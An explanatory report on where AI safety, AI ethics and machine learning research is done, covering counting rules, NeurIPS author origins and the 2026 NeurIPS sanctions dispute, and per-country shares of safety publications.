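# The geography of AI safety research compared with AI ethics and machine learning

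## Three research communities and the ways of counting where they are

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds and studies systems that learn from data, and nearly all current artificial intelligence uses it. Two smaller fields study what can go wrong with such systems. AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control. AI ethics research deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the effects AI systems already have on people. The three fields share methods and some members, but they are concentrated in different places, and the size of the difference depends a good deal on what one counts.

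### Venues and employers

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences. The three leading general ones are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three are held in English and are selective. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022, according to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* by MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks where leading AI researchers come from and where they work. Most authors in the wider AI literature work at universities or research academies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that company authors contributed to 7% of the roughly 1.34 million English-language AI articles from 2017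 to 2022. That estimate covers journals and preprints of every quality, so it is a poor guide to who publishes at NeurIPS.

AI ethics has two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,770 papers in the two conferences' proceedings between 2018 and July 2025. The typical author holds a university post, often in computer science but also in law, philosophy or the social sciences. Others work for advocacy groups or small institutes such as the Distributed AI Research Institute.

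AI safety research is harder to count because no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to it. Some of the work appears at general machine learning conferences, and much of the newest appears as preprints or as posts on forums such as LessWrong. To assemble a comparable set of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 from an earlier dataset and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. Their list is also a rough directory of the field's employers: company laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. Only one entry is Chinese, and it covers two groups at Tsinghua University. A collection that starts from such a list will tend to reproduce its geography, and so will any count of those papers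 by country.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mostly addressed injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. Transparency, reproducibility and weak governance came up in both. Some datasets draw the boundary between the fields differently. ETO trained a classifier on a definition of AI safety that includes robustness, explainability and unwanted bias alongside value alignment (getting a system's aims to match human values), according to ETO's *Documentation* of its Merged Academic Corpus. A paper about racial bias in a lending model, which most people would call ethics, can therefore count as safety in ETO's data. When CSET researchers used the same definition to independently label 256 of the training articles a second time, the two labels agreed for 75% of them. Even with this broad definition, ETO's *Still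 a drop in the bucket* put safety at only about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023.

### The split between safety and ethics

Mapping AI safety and AI ethics separately makes sense only if they are different groups of people, which co-authorship can help test. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses 102,329 papers from twelve conferences over 2020–2025: four in machine learning and general AI, five in natural language processing, and three specialist ones (FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning). NeurIPS supplied 15,407 of the papers, while FAccT and AIES together supplied 1,473.

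Roytburg and Miller searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that only touched on either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety (2,874 papers) or pure ethics (2,959) if all its matches came from one keyword list, and the remaining 609 as mixed. In the resulting network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same camp, compared with about half if two camps of these sizes had paired up at random.

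The 83.1% needs some care, though, because it appears to leave no room for authors who worked in both camps. The network leaves out everyone with a single paper in the set, which removes 78% of authors. Of the 4,564 who remain, 51% had work matching both keyword lists. The study's separate in-camp rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if every author in the calculation belongs to one of just two camps. The same arithmetic reproduces the figures that Roytburg and Miller report after deleting the 100 or 200 best-connected authors. So they apparently either dropped the mixed authors at this step or assigned each one to a side.

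Co-authorship distances point to a milder separation. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, so a randomly chosen ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The two networks look distinct enough to measure separately, although many researchers seem to link them.

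Roytburg and Miller did not record countries, so their study does not measure geography. They also left out preprints, where much safety work appears. The version they published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (Roytburg and Miller 2026) uses the same 6,442 papers.

### Three stages

A researcher enters these communities by first publishing machine learning research of any kind, for instance a paper at ICML, then choosing a safety or ethics topic, and finally joining a network. The safety network consists of the organisations, funders, training programmes, shared offices and forums whose members identify their work as AI safety.

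The order is a simplification. Many people enter a training programme before they have published anything, and a legal scholar who writes about algorithmic discrimination may never submit a paper to ICML. But each stage is recorded in different sources. Conference proceedings cover the first stage, and topic labels on papers cover the second. Counting people at the third stage requires staff lists, grant records, attendance figures or surveys, which are less complete.

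People from a given country can drop out at any of these points, and evidence that they drop out at one is weak evidence that they drop out at another. A researcher in Shenzhen might publish on how to stop chatbots from helping with dangerous requests, but never have applied to a safety funder or met anyone from a safety organisation. She would be included in a count of safety papers but not in a count of people in safety networks. There could therefore be few people from China in safety networks even if many safety papers came from China.

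Published work also gives an incomplete picture of how researchers in the network are connected. *What holds AI safety together*, a draft by social science PhD students on co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, places universities at the centre and describes the frontier labs (the companies training the most capable models) as "surprisingly insular". A small group of researchers with several affiliations links the rest. The finding is provisional because the students were still asking readers to check their data. Researchers with employers in two countries are also hard to place on a map. MacroPolo uses the affiliation that matches the email address on the paper.

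### Assigning a paper to a country

Even when no author has a double affiliation, different ways of counting a paper with authors in several countries can give quite different tallies. For example, a paper might have three authors at universities in the United States, including the first author, and one at a university in China.

| Counting rule | United States | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
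| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, by country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First-author counting | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Full counting gives each country a whole paper if at least one author works there. The *Documentation* for ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends, specifies this rule. Full counting shows which countries took part in a paper, but if one author works in China and three work in the United States, both countries get the same credit. Its best-known drawback, discussed in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), is that the country totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world.

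Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper among its contributors. Usually each author gets an equal share, so a paper with three authors in one country and one in another counts as 0.75 for the first country and 0.25 for the second. Splitting the credit equally between countries is simpler but cruder. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, argue against this kind of equal split with the example of a paper by ten authors, nine at one institution and one at another. Giving each institution half the credit seems wrong, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 seems to better reflect who did the work.

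First-author counting credits a paper entirely to the first author's country, on the assumption that this person usually contributed most. The assumption fails where authors list themselves alphabetically. If the Chinese author were listed first, only the bottom row of the table would flip. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reprints a chart from *The Economist* that uses this rule, placing top AI researchers by where the first author works.

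The choice of counting method matters for the United States and China because their researchers write so many papers together. In CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, joint work made up 28% of the highly cited US-affiliated AI papers of 2021 and about 17% of the Chinese-affiliated ones. Full counting counts each of those papers twice, once for each country. CSET also compared its results for 2018–2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and found that they disagreed about which country led in highly cited machine learning papers. CSET had used full counting, while the Australian institute had used author fractions. They had also used different databases and different methods of identifying machine learning papers, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to the counting rule alone.

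### Affiliation and origin

All these rules place authors by affiliation country, the country of the institution they work for. In a hypothetical example from ETO, Professor Smith was born and raised in Chicago, but her articles count for Japan once she moves to the University of Tokyo. Affiliation suits questions about where research money and laboratories are.

Publication databases do not record researchers' countries of origin. MacroPolo looked up by hand where 867 authors of 186 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2022 papers earned their undergraduate degrees, and used that country as a stand-in for origin. The margin of error is 7 percentage points. MacroPolo also recorded the country of each author's current job and the country of the employer's headquarters. A researcher at the American office of Tencent, a Chinese company, is therefore listed under "USA" for job and "China" for headquarters.

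In the four-author paper, the fractional count by affiliation is 0.75 for the United States and 0.25 for China. If two of the three authors in the United States took their first degrees in China, the count by origin is 0.25 for the United States and 0.75 for China. Both counts are correct, so anyone who wants to know whether "Chinese researchers" are absent from a field has to choose between them first. Inferring origin from the undergraduate degree can also mislead, since a student who leaves Nigeria at eighteen for a bachelor's degree in Boston is counted as American.

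### What English-language databases leave out

The large publication databases undercount China for two reasons. First, the models that identify AI papers run only on articles with an English title or abstract, as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which relies on CSET's data, explains. Second, many Chinese journals are missing from the underlying sources, so even an article with an English abstract may never reach the classifier.

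CSET used to fill part of this gap by including CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the main Chinese-language repository, in its merged corpus, as its *Counting AI Research* describes. CNKI no longer appears among the corpus's sources, and ETO attributes the difficulty of getting Chinese-language data to Chinese policies. OpenAlex, an open database that feeds the corpus, can't replace CNKI because it has largely stopped indexing CNKI publications, according to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025). *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018) cites a 2014 estimate that Web of Science, a commercial index, excluded more than 97% of Chinese-language scholarly journals.

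Nobody seems to have a good current figure for how many Chinese-language AI papers the commercial indexes miss, but an older check gives an idea. In August 2019 Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched for "machine learning" in Scopus, one of these indexes, and found 4,365 articles with Chinese affiliations. A search for the Chinese term on CNKI returned 10,733. They took this to mean rough parity between the two literatures, which is a cautious reading, since the CNKI count was about two and a half times as large.

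The language problem is much smaller for counts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where everybody publishes in English and papers from Beijing and Boston enter the proceedings on the same terms. It is worst for broad counts by topic, and it affects work published only in Spanish or Portuguese in the same way.

### The representation ratio

Raw shares are hard to compare across fields. A country with 3% of the world's safety papers might be neglecting the subject or specialising in it, depending on how much machine learning it does. The representation ratio adjusts for that:

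$$R = \frac{\text{country's share of the community}}{\text{country's share of machine learning research}}$$

A value of 1 means that the country is as well represented in the community as in machine learning generally. The country is overrepresented if the value is above 1 and underrepresented if it is below 1.

Arcadia, an invented country, produces 20% of machine learning papers and 10% of AI safety papers, and has 2% of the people in safety networks. Relative to its share of machine learning papers, its ratio is 10/20 = 0.5 for safety papers and 2/20 = 0.1 for networks. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 gives 0.2, the ratio for the last stage alone, from safety papers to networks. Arcadia therefore loses half of its proportional share when researchers choose topics and four fifths of the remainder when they join networks. A programme to interest Arcadian students in safety topics would not address the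 second loss, which is proportionally larger.

The ratio does not measure losses at the first stage. If a second country has a tenth of the world's population but 1% of its machine learning papers, 1% of its safety papers and 1% of its network members, both ratios equal 1. That suggests no shortfall, although most of the country's potential researchers never reached a conference. The ratio is also unstable for small communities. In a training programme with 100 places, that country's ratio is 1 with one participant, 2 with two and 0 with none.

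A country's safety share and its machine learning share also have to follow the same counting rule and cover the same languages. If the safety share comes from a database that omits Chinese-language articles, while the machine learning share comes from conferences where Chinese teams publish in English, China's ratio of the two will be too low even if its researchers study safety as often as researchers elsewhere.

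## Where machine learning research is done

Between 2019 and 2025, China's share of NeurIPS authors more than tripled and passed the American share. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of 675 authors from the 2019 conference and repeated the study for 2022. MacroPolo has since closed, but *China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, 2026) continued the series, applying the same method to 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

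| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers sampled | 175 | 186 | 600 |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Authors with a first degree from the US | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | 34% | 58% | 68% |

The affiliation shares for 2019 and 2022 come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The Chinese origin shares for those years come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The 18% American share comes from a New York Times article that WRAL TechWire reprinted as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.

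China's five-point lead in 2025 is small for a sample of this size. MacroPolo's margin of error for 2022 was 7 points, and would be about 4 points with 600 papers. A second set of figures makes the lead more convincing. The Economist also placed papers by the country where the first author works, and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, which are 37% and 31% of the 5,763 papers in its chart. Those shares are nearly the same as in the table. The chart seems to cover the whole main track and some papers from smaller ones, since NeurIPS accepted only 5,290 papers to its main track, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

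No other country comes close. South Korea has 244 first authors, Britain 230, Germany 210, Singapore 157 and Canada 140. Britain's 4% share is relevant to the later discussion of its AI safety organisations. The European countries in the chart, including Britain, have about 16% in total. India has 28 first authors, and Africa and Latin America together have 11. Hong Kong and Taiwan are not listed separately. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China, and The Economist presumably did the same, but it is unclear how it counted Taiwanese papers.

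Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 for AI World, a project that maps the AI industry. Their report, *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, found that China had become the largest contributor and was growing fastest. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports from the same data that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation, followed by Google and Peking University. A companion piece, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), names Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of this research.

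### Staying, leaving and returning

The rise in China's share has two sources: more of the authors started out in China, and more of those who did stayed there. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all authors who both took a first degree in China and work there:

$$0.29 \times 0.34 \approx 0.10 \qquad 0.47 \times 0.58 \approx 0.27 \qquad 0.50 \times 0.68 = 0.34$$

These products are close to China's actual shares of 11% in 2019, 28% in 2022 and 37% in 2025, so almost all of China's researchers at NeurIPS earned their first degrees there. Both rates rose steeply until 2022. Since then, the share of authors who started out in China has grown by only about three points, and most of the further rise in China's share has come from more of them staying.

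Many Chinese graduates stay in China for graduate school as well as for work. By 2025 about three fifths had continued their studies there, according to The Economist. Nine of the ten universities that had trained the most authors as undergraduates were Chinese. Tsinghua alone accounted for 4% of authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university.

A milder version of this has happened in India. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but by 2022 a fifth were working in India. Across all countries, the share of authors working outside their country of origin fell by 13 percentage points over those three years, to 42%.

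American institutions still depend heavily on researchers who started out in China. In 2025, about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, about the same share as had one from the United States. Those with Chinese first degrees made up roughly 11% of all NeurIPS authors. The denominator of China's representation ratio is about 37% when authors are counted by affiliation and about 50% when they are counted by origin.

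Few of the researchers from China who had already settled in the United States seem to have gone back. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, 100 authors had a Chinese first degree and worked at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. The ten who went to China were unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

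The Economist's finding on returnees may differ from this because the two studies follow different people. In 2019, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China, compared with 28% in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked one group of established researchers, while The Economist took a fresh sample that included many recent graduates, who face a better job market in China and more trouble with American visas. Publishing habits may also raise the 2025 figure, because the NeurIPS sample loses researchers who leave Stanford for a company that publishes little but keeps those who become professors in Beijing. The true return rate is probably somewhat below 28% but still well above the 2019 rate.

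The Economist also projects that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Their shares of top researchers would then be roughly 46% and 23%. If half of all authors still started out in China, close to nine in ten of them would have to stay there, compared with 68% now. The share who stay has risen by ten points in the last three years, so the projected growth looks too fast unless the share of authors who start out in China starts rising quickly again.

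### What conference papers measure

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample of the field, and The Economist gives two reasons to think they overstate China's share of it. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and the leading American companies increasingly don't publish their work. Researchers at those companies who don't publish may have different backgrounds from those who do. Only 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, although the list includes marketing and design staff. But a leaked list of researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China.

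Who publishes matters more for comparing machine learning with safety research than who has the most talented people, but company secrecy can distort the representation ratio. If an American company stops publishing on how it trains its models but keeps publishing safety research, the American share of machine learning papers falls while the American share of safety papers holds up. The country's ratio then rises even though nobody has changed topic. This could explain some of any American overrepresentation in safety papers.

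The American position is also stronger among papers chosen for conference talks. MacroPolo found that in 2022 the United States was still by far the leading workplace for the top 2% or so of authors, those the conference had chosen to give talks. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a researcher, analysed the affiliations on all 5,356 papers accepted at ICLR in 2026 and credited 43.7% to mainland China, 31.9% to the United States and 7.7% to Hong Kong. Among the papers selected for talks, though, American institutions led by about 40% to 30%. The ICLR figures come from 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, an article on a Taiwanese financial news site, which reports that China had passed the United States at the conference for the first time.

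Lopushanskyy's count of ICLR papers gives Europe 5.3%, about a third of its share of first authors at NeurIPS. European researchers are unlikely to avoid ICLR that much, so he probably defined Europe or divided up papers differently from the NeurIPS count. China would still lead even if these differences caused considerable error, but ratios that combine his percentages with the NeurIPS ones would be unreliable.

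Papers with authors in both countries are harder to measure. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, the journalist Will Knight counted 141 papers out of 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025 with authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 out of 4,497 the year before. Knight describes the degree of collaboration as surprising and fairly constant, although the share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%.

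Both numbers look too low. If the United States had around 1,800 papers, 141 joint ones would be about 8% of them, far below CSET's 28% for highly cited American papers in 2021. A drop that steep would be surprising, even though highly cited papers tend to come from international teams and relations between the two countries have worsened since 2021. Knight had a coding model write a script that searched the author lines for American and Chinese institutions. Such a script misses any institution it fails to recognise, though he checked as many of the results by hand as he could.

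Broader data suggest that collaboration is shrinking. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Scientific American reports that, across all sciences, the share of China's papers with American co-authors has been falling since 2017. Ideas still spread between the two countries without co-authorship. Knight found Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 63 papers with authors at American organisations.

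### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in San Diego, so the conference is subject to American law, although its largest group of authors works in China. In the handbook for the 2026 conference, published on 23 March that year, the foundation said it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to sanctioned organisations. It linked to a US government search tool to show which organisations it meant.

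The search tool covered far more than the law required of the foundation. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters explained that earlier restrictions had applied only to those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is often used for militants and drug traffickers. The tool also returned companies under export controls and companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Huawei and Tencent, which regularly present work at NeurIPS, would have been shut out. American law restricts business with such companies but does not prohibit publishing their research, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

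Chinese scientific bodies reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) called on the country's computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended venues unless the conference corrected the rule. A day later the Chinese Association of Automation made the same appeal and said it was removing NeurIPS from its own list, according to *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01.

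On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, ended travel funding for NeurIPS 2026 (*Statement*, 2026). It also barred researchers applying for CAST projects from citing papers from that conference among their main achievements.

NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. In an apology still on its home page (NeurIPS, 2026), it blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had not intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one.

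The order of events suggests that the boycott worked, which is plausible because Chinese institutions supply more than a third of the authors and a conference with over 21,000 submissions needs a great many reviewers. But the foundation gave up very little, since by its own account the law had never required the wider ban and dropping it carried no legal risk. The objections also came from well beyond China. At least six researchers publicly turned down posts as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, and one of them worked at the University of Illinois. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The episode is good evidence that Chinese researchers and their allies can get a mistake corrected quickly, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if Washington actually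 prohibited NeurIPS from publishing Huawei's papers.

A change in the law itself has a precedent. In 2004 the US Treasury, also in Washington, reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba.

CAST softened its measures after the apology but did not lift them. In a second notice, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, CAST said that researchers were free to submit and that it would attach no political or moral meaning to their choice. They could still attend with money from elsewhere, and they could apply to the relevant scientific society to have their 2026 papers recognised. CAST left the rules for 2027 onwards open.

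Some researchers were not reassured. One former area chair told The Wire China in April that many of his peers had decided against submitting because they feared it would be seen as "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. He also said that CAST and other national bodies had been asking Chinese organisers how their conferences could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." The committee's makeup partly supports his complaint. Its members' employers include Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, but most of the others are in North America and Europe.

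NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, and nobody appears to have published a breakdown of its papers by country yet. Experience at IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference, suggests that a downgrade in the China Computer Federation (CCF) rankings may have little effect on submissions. Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to IJCAI in 2026 than anyone else after the CCF downgraded it, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Visa problems kept many of them from attending.

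## Which countries publish AI safety papers

China has overtaken the United States in machine learning but not in AI safety. By ETO's count, authors at American institutions contributed to 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024, and authors at Chinese institutions to 6,772. For AI research as a whole, ETO credits China with 459,932 articles and the United States with 261,681. In each case, the leading country has about 1.75 times as many articles as the other.

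No other public count seems to compare as many countries, but the figures depend on an unusually broad definition of safety and on a model that applies it imperfectly.

### How ETO finds safety articles

ETO defines AI safety research as research that aims to make AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". This covers alignment, robustness, explainability, bias, keeping AI under control and testing deployed systems. The definition leaves out some work that safety organisations care about. It excludes research on indirect harms, such as AI gradually destabilising governments, and most policy research is unlikely to meet it.

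To apply the definition to millions of articles, ETO's staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing the label. Most look for particular keywords, venues or dates, and the rest use groups of similarly worded articles. The staff trained a statistical model on the rules' combined results for the hand-marked articles and 15,000 others. In a test, the staff had marked as safety 73% of the articles the model labelled as safety, and the model found 80% of all the articles the staff had marked as safety.

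The model is probably less accurate across the whole database. ETO drew the hand-labeled articles partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety articles must have been much more common among them than in AI research generally. When only a few percent of articles concern safety, even a low false-positive rate means that many articles are wrongly labeled as safety research.

### China's representation ratio

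The table combines ETO's figures for safety research with its figures for all AI research over the same six years. Both sets use full counting and omit articles without an English title or abstract, which makes them comparable. The ratios are calculated from the article counts, so they differ slightly from ratios of the rounded percentages.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of safety articles | Share of all AI articles | Ratio |
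|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 14% | 1.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 4% | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 4% | 1.0 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 2% | 1.1 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 2% | 0.9 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 2% | 3% | 0.5 |

For China the calculation is

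$$R = \frac{0.12}{0.25} = 0.48$$

so China publishes about half as many safety articles as its AI output would suggest. Dividing ETO's 12% by China's 37% of NeurIPS authors would give 0.32, but that mixes two counting rules and two very different sets of papers.

Other large Asian countries have similar ratios, with India at 0.4 and Japan at 0.5. South Korea ranks seventh in AI research but isn't in the top ten for safety, so its ratio is at most 0.64. An explanation based only on Chinese politics would be hard to apply to Japan. Britain has some of the best-known safety organisations in the world but publishes only about its proportional share of safety papers.

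The same gap appears among the most-cited tenth of articles. The United States has 30% of those articles in safety and 24% in AI, while China has 16% and 33%, so China's ratio is again about 0.5. This suggests that the gap isn't only due to China publishing many applied engineering papers that have little to do with safety, since little-noticed engineering papers should be rare in this group. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, for example, published 1,834 AI articles in the period, more than Meta, and they averaged about ten citations each.

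Nearly 14% of both Chinese and American safety articles are among the most-cited tenth. Tsinghua University has more of these highly cited safety articles (145) than any other institution, followed by Carnegie Mellon (126). India's output grew by 1,481% from a very small base, but only 100 of its 2,327 articles (about 4%) are among the most-cited tenth, so this growth has not yet had much influence.

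China is catching up quickly, which the six-year totals also don't show. Its safety output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and its AI output by 119%, so safety roughly doubled as a share of Chinese AI research. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, China published about 2,100 safety articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500. On that assumption, safety's share of AI articles in China was about 40% of its share in the United States, up from 23% in 2019. These estimates are rough, partly because ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

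### Why the American share fell

The American share of safety articles halved over three editions of ETO's figures. The first row below comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and the other two come from later updates.

| Years | Safety articles | US share | China share | US share, most cited | China share, most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
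| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of this fall must come from changes to ETO's data. The second edition's figures imply 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), compared with 11,829 in the third. The third edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was growing throughout, so the count should have risen. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the changes. ETO rebuilt how it matches authors to institutions and countries, which lowered some publication counts. It also removed Web of Science, losing about 7% of publications, although it found the loss fairly even across regions.

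Missing affiliations probably also account for some of the fall. ETO counts articles with no recorded country in the worldwide total but can't credit them to any country, which lowers every country's share. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57% for safety articles, compared with 70% for AI research as a whole, even though joint papers count more than once. The difference is larger among the most-cited articles, at 73% for safety and 94% for AI. Researchers in other countries are unlikely to have written more than a quarter of the most-cited safety articles, so many of these articles probably have no recorded country. Preprints are one likely reason, since they often enter databases without their authors' affiliations.

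The second edition supports the same conclusion. It had about 15,000 more articles than the first, but the United States, China and Europe together gained only about 5,700. India, Canada, Australia and Japan could not easily have supplied the other 9,300, because together they had only 5,930 articles in all six years of the latest edition.

Some of the American decline seems to be real. If missing affiliations affect both countries' articles equally, they don't change the ratio of American to Chinese safety articles. That ratio fell from 3.3 in the first edition to 2.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third. The effect may be unequal, for instance if American authors post more preprints, but the difference would have to be large to explain the whole change.

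China's ratio is 0.48 in both editions, while the American ratio has dropped from 2.2 to 1.5. The first-edition figure for China is based on ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which gives the country 25% of AI articles for 2017–2022. Unattributed articles were lowering every country's safety share during this period, so China's stable ratio suggests that its true ratio rose.

China's ratio of 0.48 is lowered by missing country data and raised by wrongly labeled articles. Counting only articles credited to the ten leading countries raises the ratio to about 0.6, because China has 21% of those credits in safety and 36% in AI. If 27% of the articles labeled as safety research are mislabeled, and those articles are spread across countries in proportion to their AI research, China's ratio for genuine safety articles is only about 0.3. Making both corrections gives a little under 0.5, so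 the original figure may be about right for ETO's definition of safety research.

ETO has also applied the same safety classifier to OpenAlex, so anyone could check some of this by counting the safety articles that have no country or redoing the ranking with fractional counting.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 study defined AI safety more narrowly than ETO does, which gives a different picture of the field's size. The researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety (misalignment and risks from the most capable systems), truthfulness and reliability (including explainability), ethics and fairness, and everything else. ETO would count a typical fairness paper as safety, but this study counts it under ethics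 and fairness.

The model classified 2,328 papers as safety papers. They made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, before NeurIPS had taken place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a separate classification and found nearly the same pattern, with 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The increase is therefore unlikely to result only from how one model classified the papers, although no classifier can sharply separate safety from neighbouring subjects.

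Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest subject, with 657 papers. Training models to follow human intentions was second, with 457. Some of the safety organisations' favourite topics were rare. Only nine papers dealt with control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Much of this work appears outside the conferences.

Most of the conference papers seem to come from outside the safety network. The team searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a tie in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could get. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this raises the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%. A more serious limitation is that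 the team could find only organisations already on its list. If the list covers China as thinly as the one Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used, some Chinese groups that identify with AI safety will look unconnected.

The team published no breakdown by country, but someone could make one by collecting the authors' institutions from the papers. The team's public files link each paper to its page on OpenReview, the site that hosts the conferences' submissions. The data on ties to safety organisations can't replace this breakdown, because it covers only about 600 papers. For ICLR 2026, Lopushanskyy's count of all accepted papers already provides a denominator. Nobody seems to have applied his method to that year's safety papers yet, which would give the first representation ratio for China under a narrow definition.

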